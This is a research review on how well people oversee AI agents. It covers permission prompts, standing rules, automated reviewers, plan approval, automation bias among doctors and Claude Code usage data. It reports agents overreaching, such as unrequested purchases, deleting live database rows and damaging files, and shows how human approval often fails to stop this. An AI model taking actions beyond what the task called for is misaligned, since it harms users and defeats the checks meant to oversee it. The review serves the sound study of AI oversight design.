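Yan compared three designs. One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, a model that let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions, all needed for the day, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

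| | Approve everything | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the approve-everything group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated-review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from the approve-everything group remained statistically significant after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups.

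Rules cut the number of prompts but did not reliably lower the total time. By Yan's figures, the rules group spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves roughly 31 seconds of the total for writing the rules. Because people write the rules only once, the saving could add up over many days, as Yan expects.

Overreach actions went ahead mainly because participants approved them when prompted, not because they had written reckless rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only ten, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, 199 led to a prompt, and participants approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran under an "allow" rule, bringing the total that went ahead to 148.

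"Ask" protects the user only if she later says no. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreach action without stopping anything the simulated day required. Participants couldn't have known that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Some also changed their minds. Before the day began, everyone had said how the assistant should handle various actions. The rules group later got 56 prompts for overreach of a kind they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them.

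The rules group also approved more of the overreach prompts they saw, at 67%, compared with 40% in the approve-everything group and 46% in the automated-review group. Part of this gap could come from who saw the prompts. Someone who chose "never" for spending didn't get the question about the lounge pass, so the people who did get it may have been more permissive. But that can't explain the group's low overall blocking rate, which also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't test that explanation.

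In the automated-review group, the results depended heavily on what happened to suspicious actions. The model passed all seven overreach actions to a person, but people then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, no overreach would have gone ahead, but the assistant would also have failed to do three things the day required, including booking the ride to the airport.

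### Problems with Yan's comparison

In this study, an action counts as overreach if the day's goals didn't call for it, whether or not the participant liked it. A phone call to the airport to confirm the flight counts, and at least 84% of the people asked about it in each group approved. Similarly, someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want the insurance. Some approvals therefore weren't mistakes from the user's point of view, so the blocking rate only approximates how often people caught actions they didn't want. The pattern holds without the phone call, with the rules group approving 61% of overreach prompts, compared with 32% in the approve-everything group and 40% in the automated-review group.

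The simulation took about 11 minutes, and the assistant had no access to anyone's real messages or money. People who let it read fictional bank transactions might behave very differently with their own accounts. The four categories were also broad. A user couldn't write a rule that allowed paying for the ride but not for the lounge, which may be why so many people chose "ask". The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show that writing rules caused the extra approvals.

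Recruitment is another weakness. Yan assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was too small. Without the later recruits, the rules group has only 16 people, but the result is if anything stronger. Those 16 blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the approve-everything group and 19 points less than the automated-review group.

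If each group was equally likely, about 31 of the first 94 participants should have ended up in the rules group. Only 16 did, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large. Some people may have quit when they had to write rules, in which case those who stayed may differ from the people in the other groups.

### Checking the plan and checking the result

Zhou and colleagues tested checks in the middle of a task, but users can also step in at the start or review everything at the end. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied the start of a task and the steps that follow. Their 248 participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. Half could edit the assistant's plan before it began. About half of each group supervised the work step by step, approving or correcting each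 action. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, already an old model when the study appeared.

Averaged over the six tasks, the assistant got the right result 54% of the time when users were not involved, 53% when they supervised the steps, 47% when they edited the plan and 56% when they did both. None of these differences was statistically reliable, and the results for individual tasks are more informative than the averages.

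In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Every run failed when users couldn't edit the plan. When they could, only 10% to 13% of runs succeeded, because most people left the flaw in place. In the alarm task, the original plan was correct, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from about 92% to 78%.

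For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of runs succeeded when no one supervised the steps, compared with 22% to 23% when someone did. Approving a correct plan can't prevent this kind of error, because the agent makes it while carrying out the plan.

He et al. also asked whether participants trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit it, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task. Taking part in planning didn't improve people's judgment of which plans to trust, but it made the work more demanding.

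It's impossible to tell from this study whether people check more carefully when the stakes are high, because all three high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones. The stakes were also imaginary. A participant overseeing a $12,000 credit card payment, for example, earned a bonus of five pence for getting it right.

In the study, participants who rated themselves as more familiar with such systems, or more experienced with language models or automatic assistants, tended to trust the assistant more and see less risk in using it. However, these ratings had almost no correlation with correct execution (between −0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1). Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were also slightly worse at telling whether the execution had succeeded (a correlation of −0.20).

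This fits the product manager who has used an agent for a year and still can't judge its commands. But it is weak evidence, because the correlations cover all 248 people, including 63 who watched the assistant do everything and could not improve its results. The ratings also measure experience with AI tools, and nobody asked the participants how much they knew about foreign exchange.

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge work that agents had finished, such as screening CVs for a job or sorting news articles. In some sessions, participants used an ordinary chat window with a progress list and the final output. In others, the same people could also open a diagram of the agent's steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs. This is review after the fact, not an approval checkpoint, but the same display could be useful before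 an agent sends or publishes its work.

Participants judged the work correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and in 7 of 23 with chat alone (30%). The benefit depended on the kind of mistake. When the instructions had mixed up which articles should go to Slack and which to a spreadsheet, five of six people noticed with the diagram, which shows where the articles went, compared with one of six without it. When the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location, an error the diagram doesn't reveal, three of six noticed with the diagram and two of six without it.

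People who looked only at the output were right in one session out of ten, while those who compared sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23. This may not mean that comparing sources helps people find the error, because someone who already suspects a problem has more reason to compare them.

Every task in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the diagram also makes people reject good work. Seven participants had recent experience of building automated workflows, but Wu and colleagues compared them with the others only on how they preferred to repeat a task, not on how many errors they found.

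Reviewers may not realise they have missed anything. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily identified the problem when something visibly failed, but when the code looked fine, they often missed the defect and were highly confident in their judgment. Asking users how sure they are may therefore be a poor way to decide who needs another check.

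### Why the catch rates can't go in one ranking

The table shows why the results don't mean that Yan's participants, who had no software background, were four times as good as Anthropic's professional testers.

| Experiment | Reviewers | What was wrong | How common it was | Share refused or doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A clearly dangerous command | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
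| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | A request that broke the user's instructions | 6 of 12 requests | 45% to 76%, depending on the prompt |
| Yan | 113 people outside the software industry | An action that the task didn't call for | 7 of 18 actions | 40% to 60%, depending on the design |
| He and colleagues | The 127 participants who couldn't edit plans | A flawed plan | 3 of 6 tasks | 3% to 21%, depending on the task |
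| Wu and colleagues | 20 regular agent users | An error in finished work | Every task | 30% with chat, 65% with the diagram |

The rarity of bad requests could alone make a large difference. Someone who finds one every minute or two has good reason to keep looking, while Anthropic's testers could answer dozens of harmless prompts before the only dangerous one. The participants also understood their job differently. Yan told people to decide as if they were supervising a new assistant, but Anthropic's testers thought of themselves as taking part in a coding study. Judging a shell command also requires technical knowledge, whereas anyone can see that a lounge pass costs $25.

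Experiments differ in what counts as approval. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants oversaw a recording of a web agent and approved its actions by letting the video continue. A participant who stopped paying attention would have approved everything, while Anthropic's testers at least had to answer the prompt.

Comparisons within a single experiment are safer, but these experiments mostly varied the prompt, the permission design or the point at which people stepped in, and did little to study users' traits. Yan excluded people who worked in software, which kept technical background low in every group. Wu and colleagues recruited only people who used agents at least once a week, so all participants had some familiarity with them. He and colleagues measured familiarity but couldn't isolate the effect of stakes. None of the five experiments in the table measured whether people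 who knew the subject of a task caught more errors, and none exposed participants to a real loss from a bad approval.

A database engineer might refuse a command that marks every order as shipped, while a product manager might approve it. To test this, researchers have to show both of them the same command on the same screen, after the same number of harmless commands.

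## Experiments on whether experts catch more AI errors

Medical researchers have come close to running that test. They give junior and senior doctors the same kind of scan or case with an AI's opinion, make some of the opinions wrong, and count how often the doctors accept the wrong ones.

Accepting advice differs from approving an action, though. A radiologist has the scan and must reach a diagnosis anyway, so she can form her own view and compare it with the AI's. A user who gets a permission prompt sees the request but often very little of the evidence behind it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that judging a search result is much less demanding than keeping track of an agent's plan while the agent carries it out.

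A user who distrusts a command only has to refuse it, but a radiologist who distrusts the AI still has to find the right diagnosis. If she rejects a wrong suggestion and then makes a different mistake, her answer still counts as wrong, so her accuracy under wrong advice is a lower bound on the share of wrong suggestions she rejected. However, AI errors are common in these studies, which probably keeps participants more alert than they would be in their normal work. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing experts with novices than for predicting how many errors anyone would catch in practice.

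### Three tests on radiologists

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

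| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong.

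That gap is much smaller than the sixfold gap in the $500 example, but it could still affect who should see a prompt. If these accuracy figures were catch rates, the novice's review would prevent $1.98 of expected loss, just under its $2 cost, and the expert's would prevent $4.55.

The table probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because right advice presumably helped the radiologists perform better than they would have alone. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* by having nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the software had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none.

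Three of the readers were trainees with at most a year of experience in neuroradiology. Without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the falsely marked spots had no aneurysm. With the AI, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three moderately experienced readers were certain in 18 readings without the AI and 14 with it, a change that could easily be due to chance. The three specialists were certain in 19 readings both times.

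This is the clearest result in favour of expertise, but each experience level had three readers. The study also tested only false alarms. Several readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss as little as possible, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked. A specialist who is good at dismissing false marks might do worse when the software fails to mark a real aneurysm.

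The most recent of the three experiments used written cases instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was right for some residents and wrong for others. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, while the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation.

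The junior residents chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The senior residents' accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.7% to 89.3%. In the cancer cases, a wrong estimate reduced the juniors' accuracy from 92% to 48%.

Differences between the tasks probably explain why residents could disregard wrong advice but very experienced radiologists in the 2023 study couldn't. The residents had written reports stating what the images showed, so anyone who knew what those findings meant could see that the risk figure didn't fit. The wrong figures were also far off, typically by about 41 percentage points. The radiologists in the 2023 study had to interpret the mammogram itself, after ten correct suggestions in a row had encouraged them to trust the AI.

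If that explanation is right, expertise helps most when the screen shows the evidence in a form the expert can check against the AI's claim. The database engineer would then be good at catching errors when the prompt shows the full command, and much worse when it shows only "update order records".

### Doctors with training in AI

Teaching reviewers about AI is cheaper than making them specialists. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in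 three of the six cases.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who got error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

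These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the correct recommendations were equally useful to both groups, the flawed ones lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points per case and top-diagnosis scores by about 37 points, even though participants did not have to look at the recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

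ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the test doesn't depend on the model's quality. A better model would change how often a doctor sees such errors.

The trial shows that doctors with 20 hours of training can still be misled by wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because both groups received it. Untrained doctors given the same flawed recommendations might have lost 14 points or 30, but the trial didn't include any. The trial also concerns AI literacy, which is closer to system familiarity than to domain expertise, and the physicians in both groups had medical degrees.

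People may not be able to tell from experience whether AI advice is helping them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* followed 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. So the students noticed the AI's influence but apparently couldn't tell whether it had helped.

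Letting users set their own checkpoints by how helpful the agent seems is risky, because the people least able to spot its errors may have the best reasons to rely on it. The students who started weakest also gained the most from AI. The trainees reading brain scans were in the same position. With the software, they found every real aneurysm, up from 69% without it, but it also led them to report false ones.

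### Experts who reject good advice

Some studies don't find that experts are harder to mislead, or even that they treat AI advice differently. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 34 studies that looked at clinicians' expertise. In nine of them, AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts. It helped non-experts more in six and experts more in two.

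Ten of the studies examined whether expertise changed how clinicians used the AI's advice, and the results were mixed. An earlier version of the review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, counted 11 such studies, of which four found that experts followed the AI less often than novices did and seven found no clear relationship.

Even the four are ambiguous, because an expert who follows the AI less often might be catching its errors or ignoring its good advice (the medical equivalent of a wrongful refusal). Only catching errors is a reason to ask for her approval.

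Some evidence suggests that experts ignore good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors examining people with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. When the AI was right, experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, and less likely to switch from an incorrect diagnosis to a correct one. Both differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), so the study needs repeating before anyone bases a product on its results.

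*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Professors of ear medicine accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of these disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents.

The professors' extra scepticism had little clear benefit. They rejected the AI's advice 26 times and reached the right diagnosis in only 11 of those cases. Senior residents were right at about the same rate, in 14 of 30 rejections. By subtraction from the study's totals, junior residents were right in 8 of 48. When clinicians of any level accepted the AI's advice, they were right 96% of the time. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the 15 cases the professors misdiagnosed, so those rejections weren't necessarily all mistaken. Still, a person who overrules a mostly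 accurate AI needs to judge well when to do it, and in this study seniority brought only part of that skill.

With the AI, the specialists who read the brain scans found about as many real aneurysms as without it and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The senior residents in the breast-imaging study also kept their accuracy when the AI was right. A test has to include good actions as well as bad ones to distinguish reviewers like these from people who simply reject many actions.

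### Being made to think first

A user's thinking style might matter as well as her knowledge. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people recruited online, using a task that needs no professional training. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

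Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes a confidence rating. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think. Depending on the design, they gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group had no AI.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. With the three thinking designs, people picked correctly 27% of the time, still well below the 49% for people with no AI. The designs also reduced the share of people who followed the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the designs made no difference to accuracy.

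Buçinca and colleagues report these results for the three designs combined and found no significant differences between them. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down in general, but it doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting half a minute.

They also used four questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. The table gives the results for the questions where the AI was wrong.

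| | Higher half, suggestion at once | Higher half, thinking designs | Lower half, suggestion at once | Lower half, thinking designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of what to remove | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the thinking designs helped people with a high need for cognition more. On the whole task, that half of the participants gained nine percentage points, while the other half gained three, which could be chance. But on the first step, choosing what to remove, the two halves had similar gains of 21 and 17 points. They tested each half separately and don't report a test of whether the gains differ. A difference between the halves is plausible, but much less certain than the finding that the designs helped on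 average.

In the columns for people who saw the suggestion at once, those who enjoy thinking were no better at resisting a wrong suggestion. They followed it more often than the other half did, partly because the other half made more mistakes of their own. Enjoying thinking apparently helped only when the design gave people a reason to think. This experiment therefore doesn't support removing checkpoints for users who say they like solving puzzles.

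The half of participants who enjoy thinking more also gave lower ratings for liking and trust to the designs that prompted thought than to the ordinary ones, while the other half showed no such preference. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using stricter designs with people who enjoy thinking less, since they might benefit more and still accept them, but this is still a conjecture.

### Stating a reason before approving

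Mitchell and colleagues propose similar ideas for AI agents. With "pre-commitment", a user records her own view or decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. With "reasoning probes", she has to answer a short question at a high-stakes moment, such as what assumption her approval rests on. Both are meant to interrupt the habit of clicking yes, and a recorded view can also be checked later.

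Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on earlier research into automation and decision-making, and they didn't test either idea on people supervising agents. The nutrition experiment is encouraging for pre-commitment, but only one of its three designs used it, and the task was choosing ingredients. A person can decide which food has the most carbohydrate before seeing the AI's answer, but a user at an approval checkpoint has less to commit to, because she can't have a view about a shell command she hasn't seen.

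Before the agent shows its command, it might ask how many orders the user expects it to change. A product manager who can't read the database language may still know that about 40 orders left the warehouse today. If the next screen shows that the command would change 80,000, he has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on technical knowledge. A question about the assumptions behind the command would get nothing useful from him, though it might make an engineer look for a missing clause. The wording of the question would have to depend on what the user knows, and a designer would have to test it before relying on it.

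Such questions also take time, and users who had to write a sentence before archiving each newsletter would soon answer without thinking. The paper limits this problem by reserving the questions for high-stakes moments.

### What expertise changes

In the radiology studies, domain experts usually catch more AI errors, though how many more depends heavily on the task. They also review faster. With AI assistance, specialists in the aneurysm study took an average of 118 seconds per scan, while trainees took 164. A specialist's review would therefore cost more than a trainee's only if her hourly rate were over 39% higher. The software sped up everyone, including the trainees it misled, so a quick decision doesn't by itself show that the reviewer is an expert.

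Expertise also determines which questions are worth asking a reviewer. A senior resident can judge whether a 20% cancer risk fits the findings in a report, while a junior resident may only be able to check whether the report belongs to the right patient and whether the recommended scan has already been done. Those simpler checks are still useful, so a designer who can't find an expert could ask whoever is available questions like these.

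Some pressures to accept an AI's output have little to do with knowledge. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted the aneurysm was real. An engineer might similarly approve an action that her company's approved tool has rated as safe, because that decision is easier to defend. Seniority does not rule out ordinary bias either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* cites earlier research in which clinicians showed overconfidence and confirmation bias much as other people do.

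Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who relied too much on an agent when they worked in an unfamiliar programming language. Others assumed that the agent would do what its plan said, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. A developer with twenty years of experience in one language might look like an expert in her employer's records but review code in another language like a novice.

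Expertise can also fade. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills operators need when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think the same applies to agents, and they recommend that people regularly do their own work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, but warn that employers could misuse the results to rate their staff. A company that did this carefully, with harmless requests mixed in, could learn how well an engineer currently reviews database commands.

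## Usage records from deployed systems

Companies that run agents keep records of how people use them on real projects, where a bad approval can do real damage. These records show that a user approved an action, but they don't show whether the approval was correct, because nobody planted errors in the work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by number of sessions, a measure of system familiarity. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from a user's message to the point where the agent stops.

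Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, designers could show regular users fewer prompts and give them a better view of the running agent. But the rates of automatic approval and interruption could both rise for other reasons.

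### Other reasons for the same pattern

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, and users had to learn that auto-approve existed before they could choose it. Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have wanted the setting from their first day but discovered it later. New users already ran one session in five without prompts, so some evidently didn't need long experience before using auto-approve.

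Drop-out could produce the same rise without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the product before their 750th session, auto-approvers make up 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%. Anthropic's footnotes discuss default settings and harder tasks, but not drop-out. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users probably differed from the typical new user from the start.

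The agent also improved while these users were gaining experience. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Some users may have turned off the prompts because the agent had become more reliable. If so, a beginner who started in January had the same reason to turn them off.

Longer turns could explain the rise in interruptions. If a user has a 1% chance of stepping in at each action, she interrupts about 5% of five-action turns and about 9% of turns with nine or ten actions, without being more watchful. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and about 12 when she seemed to be an expert. Those ratings concern expertise, not time with the product,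 but if regular users' turns lengthen similarly, their interruption rate per action may not have risen.

Regular users may also take on harder work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that heavy users of OpenAI's Codex run longer and more complex tasks than occasional users and are more likely to have several agents working at once. More than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone running three agents can't watch them all closely, so they probably monitor them by checking in from time to time.

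### What an interruption tells us

Users interrupt AI agents for many reasons that have little to do with safety. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves in 14%. Some of these interruptions may have stopped overreach, but the published list of reasons has no separate category for it.

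Records collected independently of Anthropic show fewer interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, with about 69% of the data coming from Claude Code. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. However, these developers had installed a tool to log their agent sessions, so they are unlikely to be beginners with agents.

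Users objected in their next message in 45.7% of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. They did this ten times as often as they interrupted the agent, so counting only interruptions misses most of their corrections.

### Harder tasks and the agent's own questions

Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or sending a message) on the simplest tasks, but 67% on the most complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. It couldn't test the second explanation because these records don't show how long anyone had used an agent.

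Claude estimated both complexity and human involvement from the text of each call. It sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none, so the percentages are upper limits. They also do not measure approvals, since someone who writes detailed instructions and then leaves may count as involved.

Complex tasks don't necessarily have high stakes. Writing a compiler is hard, but the user can throw away a bad one, whereas a careless email to a customer is easy to send and hard to take back. Claude estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls were irreversible. If the software could reliably recognise those calls, a checkpoint for them alone would appear about once every 125 calls, rarely enough that a person might still read each one.

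Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval or confirmation. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude has some ability to recognize when it is unsure, but admits that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

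Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Their data includes other companies' agents, and the two studies may count questions differently. Anthropic's result may also be out of date, since Anthropic now uses its automated-review mode to encourage Claude not to stop for clarifying questions.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In August, it reported a figure of 97%, which it said suggested that many people click yes by reflex, though it acknowledged that most of the requests were probably safe and routine.

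With p again as the error rate, d as the catch rate and f as the share of correct actions refused, the approval rate is

(1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × (1 − d)

Users with the same approval rate can differ widely in how many wrong actions they catch. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong. A user who catches 60% of the wrong actions and refuses 2% of the correct ones approves about 97% of all prompts. A user who catches only 10% of the wrong actions and refuses 3% of the correct ones also approves about 97%.

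The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% is just as ambiguous, because people may have become less attentive or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The strongest evidence of inattention remains Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also reports that some practitioners admit to clicking through repeated prompts.

Even an attentive user may approve a bad action if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had auto-approve on in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often such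 prompts mislead people.

### Why people reject more plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That seems plausible, since even a product manager can follow a plan in ordinary language and spot a step they didn't ask for.

But a rejection means something different in each case. Anthropic lets a user who rejects a plan keep planning and tell Claude what to change, so rejection is an ordinary way to revise a plan. It also wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. People who choose plan mode presumably also want to discuss the approach. The 39% figure therefore shows that people use plan approval to steer the agent, but it doesn't measure what share of bad plans they catch. In He and colleagues' experiment, people could edit the plan, and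 most still left a serious flaw in place.

The first option on the standard menu approves the plan and switches to automated review, so a user who picks it may not have to approve anything after the plan. Another option keeps manual approval of each edit.

### Broad rules and skipped prompts

Many users have already removed most of their approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code in a terminal had written at least one standing rule that allowed shell commands, according to Anthropic, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly equivalent because the agent can write and run any program. Anthropic does not make clear whether those two percentages are shares of all users or only of those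 who had written rules, so the proportion of users with such broad rules could be about 48% or about 24%.

62% of users had skipped permission checks altogether at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Settings files don't record what users believed they were allowing. An engineer may know exactly what a Python rule permits and accept the risk because her agent runs in a sandbox, while a product manager may have thought he was approving only one script.

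These rules also make the approval rate harder to interpret, because it counts only the prompts that people still see. If a user has already allowed her routine commands, the remaining requests should be less routine, and she should refuse a larger share of them. The refusal rate fell instead, but the two figures come from different months and a fast-growing group of users, so the fall doesn't show whether any one person refused less often.

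### Harm under manual approval and automated review

Anthropic compared the two modes in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. At a severity of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions under automated review. The share was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level.

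This is the only one of Anthropic's comparisons that covers harm in people's own work, but it leaves out how often the safety system flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 under automated review. Serious unrequested harm would then have occurred in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of those under automated review, so automated review would have the higher count despite its lower rate among flagged sessions.

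The users weren't comparable either, because people had to opt in to automated review at the time, and those who did may have been more careful or worked on safer projects. Standing "allow" rules may also account for part of the gap. Claude Code ignores the broadest of these rules during automated review but applies them in manual mode, so the harmful command may have run in some manual sessions without anyone seeing a prompt.

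In March, Anthropic wrote that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. In a test, the automated reviewer had missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions from staff sessions. Some of those actions were included because an employee had refused them, so a few people evidently catch actions that an automated reviewer misses.

### The new default

On 14 August 2026, automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow a week later. The published safety data covered only Claude Code, and the programmers in those records may have little in common with people who use Claude to organise their files.

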